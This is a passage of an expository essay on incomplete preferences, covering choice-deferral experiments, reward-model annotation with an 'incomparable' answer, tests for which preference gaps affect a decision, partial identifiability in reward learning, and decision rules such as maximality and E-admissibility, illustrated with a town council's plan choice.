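*Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (2022) restates a theorem by Eliaz and Ok that anyone who satisfies the weaker axiom chooses as if picking the maximal options of a transitive preference relation that may have gaps. The relation is also "regular", which roughly means that if there is a gap between two options, they compare differently with some third option. So if A and D were the only plans anyone ever considered, the council's willingness to choose either would count as indifference.

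An agent with gaps can also fail the weaker axiom, so failing it doesn't show that an agent has a complete ranking. Suppose the system chooses among A, C and D by picking a weight and building the plan with the top score. At some weights it would choose C over A, and at others C over D, so the axiom requires C to be acceptable when all three are available. But C never has the top score among the three, so the system never builds it.

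People may also violate transitivity, which Eliaz and Ok still assume. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports an experiment on choice under uncertainty in which failures of completeness and transitivity appeared together, and notes that nobody has yet tested a model that allows both failures.

### Letting people decline to choose

Most choice records show only the option a person picked, not everything they would have accepted. Letting people put off the choice can reveal more. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments of this kind at the University of St Andrews. The analysis covers 282 people, who each saw all 26 menus of two or more headsets from a set of five. Of these people, 128 had to pick a headset every time. The other 154 could also answer "I'm not choosing now", which cost them £1 in one experiment and 50p in the other if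 that menu was selected and they won a headset.

Among the people who could defer, 35 per cent did so at least once, at about 12 menus on average. For most of them, a model in which a person chooses only when one option is best and otherwise defers fit all their choices and deferrals better than a complete ranking did. People who could defer also chose more consistently, with 71 per cent making choices without any cycles, such as x over y, y over z and z over x, compared with 57 per cent of those who had to choose.

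Part of this difference arises because someone who makes fewer choices has fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues simulated people choosing at random from the menus where each participant had made a choice. In the group that could defer, about 10 per cent of the simulated people were consistent by chance, compared with almost none in the other group. After subtracting these percentages, the difference is much smaller, at 61 per cent against 57. A separate experiment with money lotteries found no significant overall difference in consistency.

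A personality questionnaire gives stronger evidence. Among people who had to choose, 47 per cent of the most indecisive third were consistent, against 70 per cent of the least indecisive third. Among those who could defer, 78 per cent of the most indecisive third and 72 per cent of the least indecisive third were consistent, which is not a significant difference. Having to choose seems to cause inconsistency mainly in people who find choosing hard.

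Because these participants could pick only one headset, their choices alone can't distinguish a tie from a preference. Gerasimou (2026), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, let people select as many options as they liked. Two groups of 141 people each made 50 decisions about pairs of gift cards, and one group could also defer at a small expected cost. Gerasimou compared the decisions with a complete ranking and with two models that allow gaps in the ranking. A complete ranking fitted best for about 33 per cent of people and a model with gaps for about 22 per cent, or two in five of those whom any of the models could describe. None of the three models fitted the remaining 45 per cent well.

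People may defer for reasons other than a gap. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) list unstable preferences, a wish to keep options open, a liking for randomness and the chance to learn more. In the first headset experiment, 58 people deferred even when the menu had only one headset and there was no other to compare it with. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded them from the analysis.

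Some gaps in people's rankings may also close with practice. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) describes an experiment in which people chose repeatedly from the same menus of lotteries, with no feedback. By the end, 57.5 per cent chose as if they had a complete ranking without ties, nearly twice the share at the beginning. In Sen's terms, gaps that closed this way would have been tentative.

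### Bets and gambles

Other experiments look for gaps in people's preferences between bets. In a study published in 2019, Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl let people choose a lottery with known odds, a bet with unknown odds for the same prizes, or a random device that would decide between the two. According to a summary by Costa-Gomes and colleagues, half of the participants chose the device more than once. In a follow-up, half of those who did so were never willing to pay a small amount for it, and about a third always were. Someone who likes randomising should be willing to pay for it, but someone with a gap has no reason to. An earlier version of the paper, *Revealed Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2016), attributes the gaps to people holding several probabilities for the uncertain event, as in Bewley's theory.

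Halevy and colleagues point out that a sufficiently general model of caution, with no gaps in it, could also explain a wish to mix. They try to rule this out in their own experiment. Participants bet on which of two shapes is larger. For each bet, they also state what known chance of winning the same prize they would value equally, and they may answer with a range. A computer then draws a known chance at random. If it falls inside the range, a coin toss decides whether the participant gets the bet or the known chance.

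Suppose someone gives a range of 45 to 55 per cent for both bets, and the computer draws 54 per cent. Their answers imply that, for each bet, a coin toss between that bet and the 54 per cent chance is at least as good as the 54 per cent chance alone. Now suppose another coin decides which of these two tosses the person gets. Half the time they get the 54 per cent chance, and the other half they get one of the two bets at random, which wins half the time whichever shape is larger. The overall chance of winning is therefore 52 per cent. Economists usually model caution as treating a mixture of two options as at least as good as the worse of them. This mixture should then be at least as good as a 54 per cent chance, even though it is less likely to win.

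Many of the choices in the experiment fitted a single exact probability for each bet. The rest were almost always inconsistent with the common models of caution, and often with much more general ones. These gaps must concern beliefs, because everyone wants to bet on the larger shape. Adeney is more sceptical in *Motivating Mixtures*, which reports an experiment designed to separate the explanations for mixing. Partly random choice accounted for most of the mixing, and gaps for only a small proportion.

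Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, took a more direct approach and let people report gaps in their preferences. They recruited 639 people online to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $14 if it was not a verb and $2 if it was. Participants could rank either gamble above the other, rank them exactly the same, or say that they didn't know. An algorithm estimated each person's preferences from the rankings and used the estimate to choose a gamble for them. It ignored every "don't know", so people had a reason to give a ranking when they had one and little reason to invent one.

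Although 39 per cent of participants said "don't know" at least once, they gave that answer in only about 3 per cent of all comparisons. They used it for gambles that were far apart, and used "exactly the same" for gambles that were closer together. When a gamble appeared opposite itself, 93 per cent rated the two the same and fewer than 1 per cent said they didn't know. Most participants therefore seem to have understood the difference between a gap and a tie. Gaps were about as common when Nielsen and Rigotti told people the exact odds, with 37 per cent reporting at least one, which suggests that these gaps came more from tastes than from beliefs. Halevy and colleagues object that the payment scheme doesn't guarantee that honest answers are best, and that participants couldn't teach the algorithm to randomise for them.

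The same people also compared the same gambles when they had to rank one above the other. These forced answers reversed 14 per cent of the preferences they had stated when they were free not to state one. If each reversal reveals a gap in preferences that the person was unaware of, 95 per cent of participants had at least one gap. But mistakes and changes of mind also produce reversals, so that figure is probably too high.

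### Training data with two answers

Annotators who compare a language model's answers usually have to pick a winner. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that an annotator who must choose between incomparable answers will look irrational to the system learning from those choices. For example, the annotator may pick at random and reverse the choice when the same pair comes up again. In their model of an AI assistant, this apparent irrationality affects how far the assistant stays under human supervision. The assistant always defers to a fully rational person, but it defers to an error-prone one only if it keeps track of its uncertainty about what the person wants.

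Forced answers also depend on what undecided people do when they have to choose. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) considers two habits, picking at random and reconsidering until they reach a definite answer. Suppose an annotator would answer "A" 30 per cent of the time, "B" 10 per cent and "undecided" 60 per cent if all three answers were allowed. If only A and B are allowed, the annotator will choose A 60 per cent of the time if they pick at random when undecided, and 75 per cent if they reconsider. A Bradley–Terry model would put A's reward above B's by 0.41 in the first case and 1.10 in the second. The forced answers can't show which habit produced them, or whether the annotator was ever undecided.

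Another common practice is to treat undecided annotators as irrational and drop the pair they were judging. This keeps random answers out of the data but also discards evidence about where objectives conflict.

### A model with four answers

Simone Drago and colleagues propose an alternative in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*. The annotator sees two trajectories, which are step-by-step records of what an AI system did, and can answer that the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. The model gives each trajectory a list of d utilities, one for each objective, in place of a single reward. Let δ be the list of differences between the two trajectories, first minus second. Each answer gets a score:

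- first better: half the sum of the differences
- second better: minus half the sum of the differences
- equally good: α
- incomparable: γ√d · sd(δ) + β

Here sd(δ) is the standard deviation of the differences, which is large when one trajectory is far ahead on one objective and far behind on another. α and β determine how readily the annotator answers "equally good" and "incomparable", and γ determines how sensitive the annotator is to conflict. The probability of an answer is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the four scores. With a single objective and only the first two answers, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

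Using the town's scores as utilities, with α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 0.71, the model predicts these answers.

| Pair | First better | Second better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and E | 47% | 6% | 29% | 17% |
| A and B | 2% | 4% | 4% | 89% |
| A and D | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | over 99% |

With two objectives and β = 0, setting γ to 1/√2 (about 0.71) makes "incomparable" score higher than either preference exactly when each plan is ahead on one objective. With γ = 1, a plan that is 7 points ahead on time and 1 point ahead on quiet would score 4 for "better" and 4.24 for "incomparable", even though it is better on both objectives. The conditions that Drago and colleagues set for a sensible model don't exclude this because, apart from ties, they cover only cases where the differences are very large and equal in size on every objective.

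A developer trains the model by minimising a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the annotator's answer. This is easiest when the loss is *convex*, meaning that its curve never rises above the straight line between any two of its points, because any local minimum is then the lowest value overall. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets their conditions can have a loss that is convex in δ for all four answers.

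The town example shows why. Suppose the annotator calls A and D incomparable. With the numbers above, the loss is about 0.003 when δ is (7, −7) or (−7, 7). At the midpoint, (0, 0), the plans are equally good and the loss is 1.54. A convex loss can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends, so this loss isn't convex.

A model could avoid this hump only by giving "incomparable" the same probability p all along the line. "Equally good" must then be more likely than p in the middle and less likely than p far out. A convex loss that has begun to rise keeps rising at least as fast, so the probability of "equally good" must shrink to zero in both directions. By the same reasoning, the probability of each of the two preference answers is either constant or shrinks to zero at one or both ends. Together they must gain the probability that "equally good" loses, which is possible only if each rises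 to 1 − p at a different end. This value must be less than p, so p is more than one half. But "equally good" is more likely than p in the middle, so the probabilities there would add up to more than 1.

Training can therefore stop at a solution that is only locally best. Drago and colleagues prove an upper limit on the extra error this causes. The limit grows with the share of incomparable answers, so the answers that justify using the model also make it harder to fit. Their method finds the best fit with two objectives, but whether it extends to three or more is an open question. The developer also has to know the number of objectives in advance.

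Even with unlimited data, the answers don't fully determine the utilities, because the model uses only the sum and the spread of the differences. Each plan's total utility can be recovered, but with two objectives, the answers don't show which is time and which is quiet, or how much the two conflict. Suppose every plan's scores move halfway towards their own average, so that A's scores change from (9, 2) to (7.25, 3.75). If γ is also doubled, every predicted answer stays the same. But a plan at (5, 3), which is quieter than A, becomes (4.5, 3.5) and now appears worse than A on both objectives. With three or more objectives, infinitely many rotations of the utilities fit equally well, so a developer can't assume that one of the learned numbers measures safety.

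These ambiguities do not affect which choice maximises total utility. In the town, though, maximising the total means fixing w at 1/2 and choosing B, which removes the gaps that the fourth answer was meant to record. If the developer instead tries every weight on the learned utilities, and training has halved the conflict as above, the search covers only true weights from 0.25 to 0.75. With two objectives, every policy it finds is optimal for some true weight, but it may miss policies that suit more extreme priorities.

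Drago and colleagues model only conflicts between objectives, but annotators may also say "incomparable" because they lack information. In a further test with 200 people, Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the payoffs. When two gambles each had a different unknown payoff, 36 per cent of people said they didn't know how to rank them. An annotator who can't tell whether a medical answer is accurate is in a similar position. Giving annotators a separate answer for missing information would keep such cases from appearing as conflicts in the learned utilities.

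### The case for forcing an answer

Forced answers have practical advantages. Two buttons are easy to explain, a single reward is easy to maximise, and the Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the difference between rewards. Annotators also can't avoid work by answering "incomparable". Some of the people who deferred when only one headset was offered may have done so to avoid work. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that forced choices probably approximate people's tastes fairly well in simple experiments, since gaps were rare in theirs. They expect more problems with complex options, and written answers to difficult questions are usually more complex than a pair of payoffs.

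Inconsistent answers can also indicate how strong a preference is. In a Bradley–Terry model, A's reward is 1 above E's if annotators choose A over E 73 per cent of the time, and 2 above if they choose it 88 per cent of the time. If they always chose A, their answers would show that A is better than E but not by how much.

This works only if people waver because the options are close in value. Someone with a gap between A and D may also choose each half the time, which the model treats as a tie. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants reported gaps mostly between gambles that were far apart, where taking inconsistent choices as a sign of close values would be most misleading.

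Developers could keep the forced choice and add a question about why the annotator made it. In their first headset experiment, Costa-Gomes and colleagues followed each choice between two headsets by asking people whether they preferred the one they chose, found both equally good, or had chosen for another reason. The same question would let annotators mark the answers that a reward model should not treat as preferences. Asking it takes extra time, so developers might reserve it for comparisons that could change what the system does.

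## Finding the comparisons that can change the choice

Whether a comparison could change a system's choice depends on what other options the system has. How two poor plans compare doesn't affect the choice if the council can build something better than both. A system can therefore start from the choice it faces and work out which few comparisons could change it.

### The test for relevance

The procedure has four steps.

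1. List the reachable options, meaning the actions or policies that the agent can in fact carry out.
2. Remove each option if the agent prefers another reachable option to it. The maximal options remain.
3. Look for a best option among them. If there is one, take it and leave the other gaps open.
4. If there is none, go through the open comparisons between maximal options and mark each one for which some answer would change what the agent may choose.

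In the town, with w unknown, the second step removes C and E and leaves A, B and D, none of which is best. Only three of the eight open comparisons are between the remaining plans, and all three get a mark because a preference either way would rule a plan out. The comparison between C and E doesn't need an answer, since the council has no reason to build either.

Four of the open comparisons pair a remaining plan with a removed one, and these can affect the choice indirectly. For example, if the council preferred C to A, it would also have to prefer B to A. But asking the council to compare A and B directly would show which it prefers, even if A falls between B and C. So the system needs to consider only comparisons between maximal plans.

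Comparing C with E can still provide useful evidence about A and B. At every weight, C scores one point less than B, and E scores one point less than A, so anyone who uses the town's scoring rule and ranks E above C must also rank A above B.

Now suppose the council says that w lies between 0.45 and 0.55. B scores 6, while A and D score at most 5.85, so B is best. Which of A and D ranks higher still depends on whether w is above or below 0.5, but that no longer affects the choice. The council doesn't need to name an exact weight, because B is at least as good as every other plan at any weight from 3/7 to 4/7.

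*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of this test for AI agents. The agent lists the actions that would be acceptable under each completion, or way of filling in the gaps. If some action is on every list, the agent should take it. If every list has something on it but no action is on all of them, the agent should ask. If nothing meets the hard constraints, no answer about preferences will help, and the agent should propose the permitted change to the constraints that gives up the least. A group choosing a flat doesn't need to settle a disagreement about two candidates if a third is the right choice either way. If no flat fits both the budget and the commute, they need to change one of those limits.

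Li and colleagues tested language models on 4,320 small problems in matched pairs, where one problem in each pair called for action and the other for a question or a changed constraint. GPT-6-Astra chose the right kind of response 93 per cent of the time. Its error rate was about 14 per cent on the problems that called for action and less than 1 per cent on the others. For Claude-5-Sonnet, the rates were about 22 and 4 per cent. Both models reliably detected missing information but often failed to recognise when they could act without it.

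Much of this is due to the wording of the task. On a separate set of 540 pairs, GPT-6-Astra got both problems right in 77 per cent of pairs, and in 98 per cent when the instructions spelled out what an answer had to contain. The models seem able to apply the test, but they do so dependably only when the instructions are explicit.

### How many comparisons this saves

Fifteen options make 105 pairs, but finding the best option takes only 14 comparisons if someone can rank every pair without error. The system compares its current favourite with each of the other options in turn and keeps the winner. Thirteen comparisons would not be enough, because each of the other 14 options must lose at least once, as Cremer (2026) notes in *Selecting the 7th Smallest of 16 Elements Takes Exactly 28 Comparisons*.

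Ranking all 15 options takes 42 comparisons in the worst case, three times as many as finding the best one. There are 15! possible orders, about 1.3 trillion, and in the worst case each comparison rules out no more than half of those that remain. Forty comparisons can distinguish at most 2^40 orders, about 1.1 trillion, so a full sort needs at least 41. *Towards Optimal Sorting of 16 Elements* (Peczarski, 2011) used about 17,500 hours of computing time to show that 41 are not enough and the minimum is 42. *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements* (Stober and Weiß, 2022) confirmed this with a faster search.

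These figures change when neither of two options may be better than the other. *Sorting and Selection in Posets* (Daskalakis, Karp and colleagues, 2007) counts the comparisons needed in that case. To find all the maximal options, the system keeps a list of those that nothing has beaten so far, compares each new option with everything on the list, and drops the losers. The list never grows longer than the largest group in which no two options can be ranked. In the town, that group has three members. With 15 options and groups of at most three, the first three options need at most 3 comparisons in total and the other twelve at most 3 each, so 39 are enough. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that at least 27 are necessary in the worst case. If no two of the 15 options can be ranked, the system needs all 105 comparisons, because only a direct comparison can show that neither of two options beats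 the other.

Finding one maximal option takes far fewer comparisons, only 14 however many gaps there are. The system again goes through the options once, replacing its favourite only with an option preferred to it. The final favourite is always maximal. Suppose some rejected option were preferred to the final favourite. The system rejected that option after comparing it with another, and the final favourite is either that other option or something preferred to it. By transitivity, the rejected option would be preferred to the one it was compared with, so the system would not have rejected it.

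People also make mistakes, so a system may have to ask more than the minimum. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, simulated people who say how many times better one option is than another, with some random error. They point out that comparing clearly inferior options helps little if the aim is only to find the best. With 15 options, their system started with 15 comparisons and could ask up to 30 more. It stopped early once it estimated at most a 10 per cent chance that its choice was worth over 5 per cent less than the best option. This avoided between 11 and 36 per cent of the additional questions, depending on the scenario. When the system stopped early, its choice fell short by more than 5 per cent at most 9.5 per cent of the time. Accepting a small loss matters most when two options are almost tied, because finding the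 better one can take many questions and choosing the other loses little value.

### Whether a maximal option is enough

A system that stops at a maximal option may never find a best one, and a best one may not exist. Sen argues that stopping there is still sound, and rejects the common assumption that deliberation is unfinished until the chooser has found a best option.

Sen argues that leaving two options unranked need not leave a question unanswered. If Ashraf, choosing between saving Nineveh and saving a thousand lives, concludes that neither rescue is at least as good as the other, he has answered every question about how they compare. Someone who insists that one rescue must be at least as good as the other needs a further reason. Sen argues that they can't just reply that a complete ranking would help with decisions, because that assumes a maximal option is not enough to decide on.

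Sen also points to large decisions that people have made with partial rankings. Adam Smith, the Marquis de Condorcet and Mary Wollstonecraft all argued for abolishing slavery without agreeing on what a perfectly just society would look like. Sen imagines that Smith would have wanted a larger role for markets after abolition than Wollstonecraft would. This disagreement had no bearing on whether to end slavery, because both thought either future society would be better than keeping it. John Rawls's theory of justice, by contrast, starts with people agreeing on one set of principles for a just society, and its later stages depend on that agreement. If people cannot rank the leading sets of principles, it is unclear how the theory gets started.

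The weakness of Sen's position is that a "maximal" option can still be a poor one. With w unknown, D is maximal, but if the council would on reflection have settled on w = 1, D scores 2 and A scores 9. Sen does not recommend giving up early, and his argument seems strongest for assertive gaps, where the council has no hidden weight to discover. When the gap is tentative, asking the council about w might have led to A, which scores seven points higher than D.

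The rule in *Ask, Relax, or Act?* has the opposite weakness. It requires the agent to ask whenever no action is acceptable under every completion, which makes sense if one of the completions is right and somebody knows which. Ashraf has no such answer to give, and an agent that waited for one would never act. So an agent that finds a relevant gap still has to judge whether anyone can resolve it. If nobody can, the agent needs a way to choose among A, B and D.

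### What two policies have in common

So far the options have been single plans. An AI system more often chooses a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation it may meet, and a policy can lead to many outcomes. The first step of the procedure then has to list the outcomes the agent can bring about, which may depend on what other people do. Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu (2025), in *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives*, study games of chance and skill in which the opponent's preferences are the reverse of the player's and some outcomes are unranked. They look for strategies that guarantee the player an outcome, whatever the opponent does, when the player prefers no other outcome it could guarantee.

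Comparing two policies can take surprisingly little information. Let r list the reward for each event that might occur, and let f and g list how often each event occurs on average under the first and second policy. As Lazzati and Metelli (2025) set out in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, a policy's expected total reward is the sum of each event's reward times its frequency, written r · f. The first policy's advantage is therefore

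r · f − r · g = r · (f − g).

An event that happens equally often under both policies doesn't affect the choice between them. Suppose the council needs regional approval and can submit either of two applications. Both include a bridge repair that nobody has scored, and both carry an even chance that the region will insist on plan B.

| Event | First application | Second application | Difference |
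|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge repair | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Build A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Build B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Build D | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

The first application's advantage is 0.3 × (A's score − D's score), or 4.2w − 2.1. The council therefore has to compare A with D, but it doesn't have to value the bridge or compare B with anything. Leaving the comparison between A and D unresolved was harmless when the council could build B, but it matters here because both applications offer the same chance of B. If w could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55, the advantage could be anywhere from −0.21 to 0.21, so either application could be better.

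The same calculation works for any set of candidate rewards. The system finds the smallest and largest values of r · (f − g) over the set, and if both have the same sign, the comparison is settled. Lazzati and Metelli try this on a simulated three-lane road where Alice, the person whose preferences the system is learning, values balls, squares and triangles differently. They compare a policy that always steers right with one that always steers left. After six pieces of feedback from Alice, the advantage of steering right could be anything from −0.62 to 1.02, so the feedback doesn't yet settle which policy she prefers. The true figure was 0.39. A system that took an arbitrary reward consistent with the feedback could be wrong by as much as 1.64. Reporting the midpoint, 0.2, limits the possible error to 0.82.

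### Ambiguity that does no harm

Cancellation also explains why a system often doesn't need the exact reward function. Suppose we give every state s a credit Φ(s) and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The credit added on arriving in a state cancels the credit subtracted on leaving it. Over a whole run, only −Φ(start) remains, and it is the same for every policy that starts in the same state. The new reward function therefore ranks all the policies in the same way as the old one, though the two may look quite different.

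Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call a reward function *partially identifiable* when several reward functions fit the data equally well, however much data there is. By their test, this ambiguity doesn't matter for a given use if any two reward functions that would produce the same data also give the same result in that use. For example, we can't learn the reward for an impossible move by comparing whole runs, but a system that only needs a good policy for the same environment doesn't need to know it, since no policy there could make that move.

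Skalse and colleagues find that most common kinds of data pass the test when they are used to find an optimal policy in the environment that produced them. One exception is a set of error-free comparisons, which reveals only the order of the outcomes. When actions have uncertain results, even a full ranking of the outcomes can leave a relevant comparison unresolved. In the town example, plans A, B and D score 6.2, 6 and 4.8 at w = 0.6, and 8.3, 6 and 2.7 at w = 0.9. The order is the same, but an 80 per cent chance of A and a 20 per cent chance of D is worth 5.92 in the first case and 7.18 in the second, so the council should prefer B to this gamble only in the first case.

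These results assume that the learning method correctly models how people produce the data. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, and earlier work on its ambiguity assumed that people discount the future at a constant rate. Behavioural research suggests that they instead discount short delays much more steeply than long ones. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate prove that if people discount this way, their behaviour generally isn't enough to identify the correct optimal policy.

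Lazzati and Metelli raise two practical objections to the test. It is hard to check outside simple cases, and it gives only a yes or a no. A system may fail the test because two candidate rewards recommend slightly different policies, even if the agent would lose almost nothing by following the wrong one. Lazzati and Metelli instead calculate how much the agent could lose in the worst case. This seems more useful for a town council, which has little reason to meet about a gap that can lower the score by only 0.01 points.

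### When the options change

A harmless gap can start to matter when the available options change. Suppose w still lies between 0.45 and 0.55, but the council finds that it can't afford B. Of the remaining plans, A and D each score between 5.15 and 5.85, C scores 5, and E scores at most 4.85. A and D are now the only maximal plans, and the council needs to know whether w is above or below 0.5 to choose between them. The gap between A and D matters now, even though the council's preferences haven't changed, because B is no longer available to beat them both.

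New options can have the same effect. Suppose B is affordable after all and an engineer proposes plan G, which scores 10 for time and 2.5 for quiet. Its combined score is 2.5 + 7.5w, which equals B's score of 6 at w = 0.467. Over the council's range, G scores between 5.88 and 6.63, so B is now best in only part of the range. The range from 0.45 to 0.55 used to be precise enough to choose B, but now the council has to decide whether w is above or below 0.467. It can rule out A and D, because G beats them both throughout the range.

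Adding an option doesn't always raise new questions. A plan scoring 9.5 on both counts would beat every plan except G at every weight, and would beat G too unless w is above about 0.93. Within the council's range, it would make every other gap harmless. A new plan that loses to one already available changes nothing. New questions come from adding an option that the current favourite does not beat, or from losing an option that was making other gaps harmless.

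A system could therefore record why it left each comparison unresolved. If it noted that the comparison between A and D doesn't matter "while B is available", it could use that note to recheck the comparison when the budget falls. Without such a note, it would have to repeat the whole test after every change or risk relying on an outdated list of irrelevant comparisons.

### When the same actions have different results

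An agent's situation can also change when the actions already available to it start to have different outcomes. Suppose a system learns from officials who can either build B, worth 6, or apply to a national fund. Half of all applications produce a tram line and half a ring road. One candidate reward gives the tram 10 and the road 2, and another gives the tram 2 and the road 10. Under either reward, an application is worth 6 on average and the officials would be indifferent between applying and building B, so the system can't learn which reward is right from their choices, however many it observes.

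Now suppose the system becomes better at writing applications and can get the tram 90 per cent of the time. An application is then worth 9.2 under the first reward, so the system should apply, but 2.8 under the second, so it should build B. The comparison between the tram and the road now determines the system's choice, although it had no effect on the officials' choice.

The rewards can disagree by any amount. If we give the tram 123.5 and the road −111.5, they still average 6, but the improved application is worth 100. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any reward function and any two environments, we can find another reward function that gives every action the same expected immediate reward as the original in the first environment, while letting us choose any expected reward in the second for each action whose results have changed. They conclude that learning from behaviour in one environment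 can't guarantee good behaviour in another, even when the two differ only slightly.

This conclusion is weaker than it sounds if rewards have limits. If they must lie between 0 and 10, the tram's reward must be at least 2, since the road's can't exceed 10 and the two must average 6. With a 90 per cent chance of the tram, the application is worth between 2.8 and 9.2, which is still a wide range. With a 51 per cent chance, it is worth between 5.92 and 6.08. A slight change in the environment can make the two rewards disagree badly only if some rewards are enormous.

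The theorem also requires the reward to depend on the situation an action leads to. If it depended only on the current situation and the action, an application would be worth 6 whatever came of it. The reward then wouldn't reflect that the application now usually brings a tram, which may be what the council cares about.

Asking someone to compare the tram with the ring road directly avoids the problem in this example, because the answer rules out one of the two rewards. Skalse and colleagues show that, under the usual model of human error, comparisons between whole runs determine the reward for everything that can happen in the training environment, apart from changes like the credits above, which don't affect the choice of policy. They don't constrain the reward for anything else. Such comparisons therefore protect against changes in the odds of familiar outcomes, but not against outcomes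 that nobody could reach during training.

Learning from several environments can help too. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes simulations in which a system watched an expert and then had to do well in a range of environments. When the environments were equivalent for learning the reward, it made no difference where the system watched. As the environments became more diverse, methods that used demonstrations from only one increasingly stalled, and more demonstrations from it did little to improve their worst results.

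Both kinds of change are likely for an AI system whose abilities grow, because it can reach outcomes that nobody has compared and make rare outcomes common. Aumann thought it pointless to demand preferences about situations an agent will never face, but an agent with growing abilities can't be sure which situations those are. Asking about every conceivable outcome in advance would lose most of the savings from the test.

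A more practical approach is to run the test again before the agent uses a new ability, and to calculate how much could be lost because of the remaining gaps. Lazzati and Metelli's framework applies here because it can measure the possible loss from using old feedback to plan in an environment that works differently. In the example, whether the system uses its new skill to apply to the fund or builds B, it could end up 3.2 points worse off than if it had made the other choice. That seems reason enough to ask the council whether it would rather have a tram or a ring road before submitting anything.

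## Choosing when several options remain unranked

Several plans can remain after the test for relevance, and the council may have to build before anyone can say more about w. People often have to choose before they have finished judging, which Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, calls "decisional inescapability". *Optimization and Beyond* describes taking the best option, when one exists, as common ground among people who otherwise disagree. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for cases without a best option, and these rules don't all lead to the same plan.

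Most of these rules were first written for an agent with a set of probabilities, like the one in Bewley's theorem. They also apply to the town, because w enters the combined score as a probability would. For example, Plan A's score of 9w + 2(1 − w) equals the expected value of a bet that pays 9 with probability w and 2 otherwise.

Adding Plan K helps to tell the rules apart. It scores 7 for time saved and 3.5 for quiet, so its combined score is 3.5 + 3.5w. In the table, w can be anything from 0 to 1. A plan's *regret* at a given weight is the difference between its score and the highest score available at that weight.

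| Plan | Has the highest score when w is | Lowest score | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (9, 2) | 4/7 or more | 2 | 7 |
| B (6, 6) | 3/7 to 4/7 | 6 | 3 |
| C (5, 5) | never | 5 | 4 |
| D (2, 9) | 3/7 or less | 2 | 7 |
| E (8, 1) | never | 1 | 8 |
| K (7, 3.5) | never | 3.5 | 5.5 |

### Options that nothing beats

The most permissive rule is *maximality*, which allows any option that no other single option beats at every weight. Cailloux and Destercke name the statistician Peter Walley as its champion and trace it to Aumann's 1962 paper. In the town, it allows K as well as A, B and D. K qualifies because it scores above A when w is under 3/7, above B when w is over 5/7, and above D when w is over about 0.52.

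But at each weight, some other plan beats K, and a coin toss between A and B beats K at every weight. The toss averages 7.5 for time and 4 for quiet, each half a point more than K scores. It therefore seems odd to allow K.

The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule, *E-admissibility*, allows an option only if it has the highest expected score for at least one weight (or probability) in the set. This excludes K and leaves A, B and D. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) shows that no random mixture can beat an E-admissible option at every weight, because at the weight where that option comes top, the mixture's score is an average of scores that are no higher. The paper also notes that the two rules agree when there are only two options, and generally agree when the agent may choose any mixture of its options.

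E-admissibility requires more information than maximality does. A list of the council's preferences between pairs of plans would show B and K in much the same position, each unranked against A and D. To tell them apart, the system has to keep the set of weights. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) makes the general point that E-admissibility defines the acceptable choices without first defining a preference relation.

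Levi's critics object that the rule rejects sensible, cautious options. Suppose the council can afford only A, C and D. E-admissibility allows A and D, either of which might be worth only 2, and rejects C, which is worth 5 whatever w is. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues give a similar case in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. The options are a sure payment of 0.4, a bet that pays 1 if an event happens, and a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't. If the event's probability lies between 0.25 and 0.75, E-admissibility rejects only the sure payment. According to *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013), Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin raised this kind of objection against Levi in the 1980s.

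Levi's defenders can reply that the A–D toss beats C at every weight. Whether that is a reason to reject C depends on the dispute over Negative Dominance, since the council prefers neither A nor D to C. The reply also seems weaker if the council does not intend to toss a coin, because an option it is not considering would then rule out C.

E-admissibility and maximality can also allow too much. Both permit a plan scoring 9.1 for time and 0 for quiet, even though it has the highest score only when w is above 0.95. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, object that such rules let one probability function override all the others in the agent's "credal committee", the set of functions that fit its evidence. When several options pass E-admissibility, Levi adds a second step that compares them by their worst outcomes, which selects B in the town example.

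### Picking at random

Plans A, B and D are each acceptable, but choosing among them at random is not, because building B is better at every weight. B is worth 6, while drawing lots among all three is worth about 5.67 and tossing a coin between A and D is worth 5.5.

This happens because A and D don't share the top score at any weight. A toss between A and B avoids this problem, since both score 6 at w = 4/7 and nothing scores higher there. Before randomising, a system should therefore compare the mixture with the other options, treating it as an option itself.

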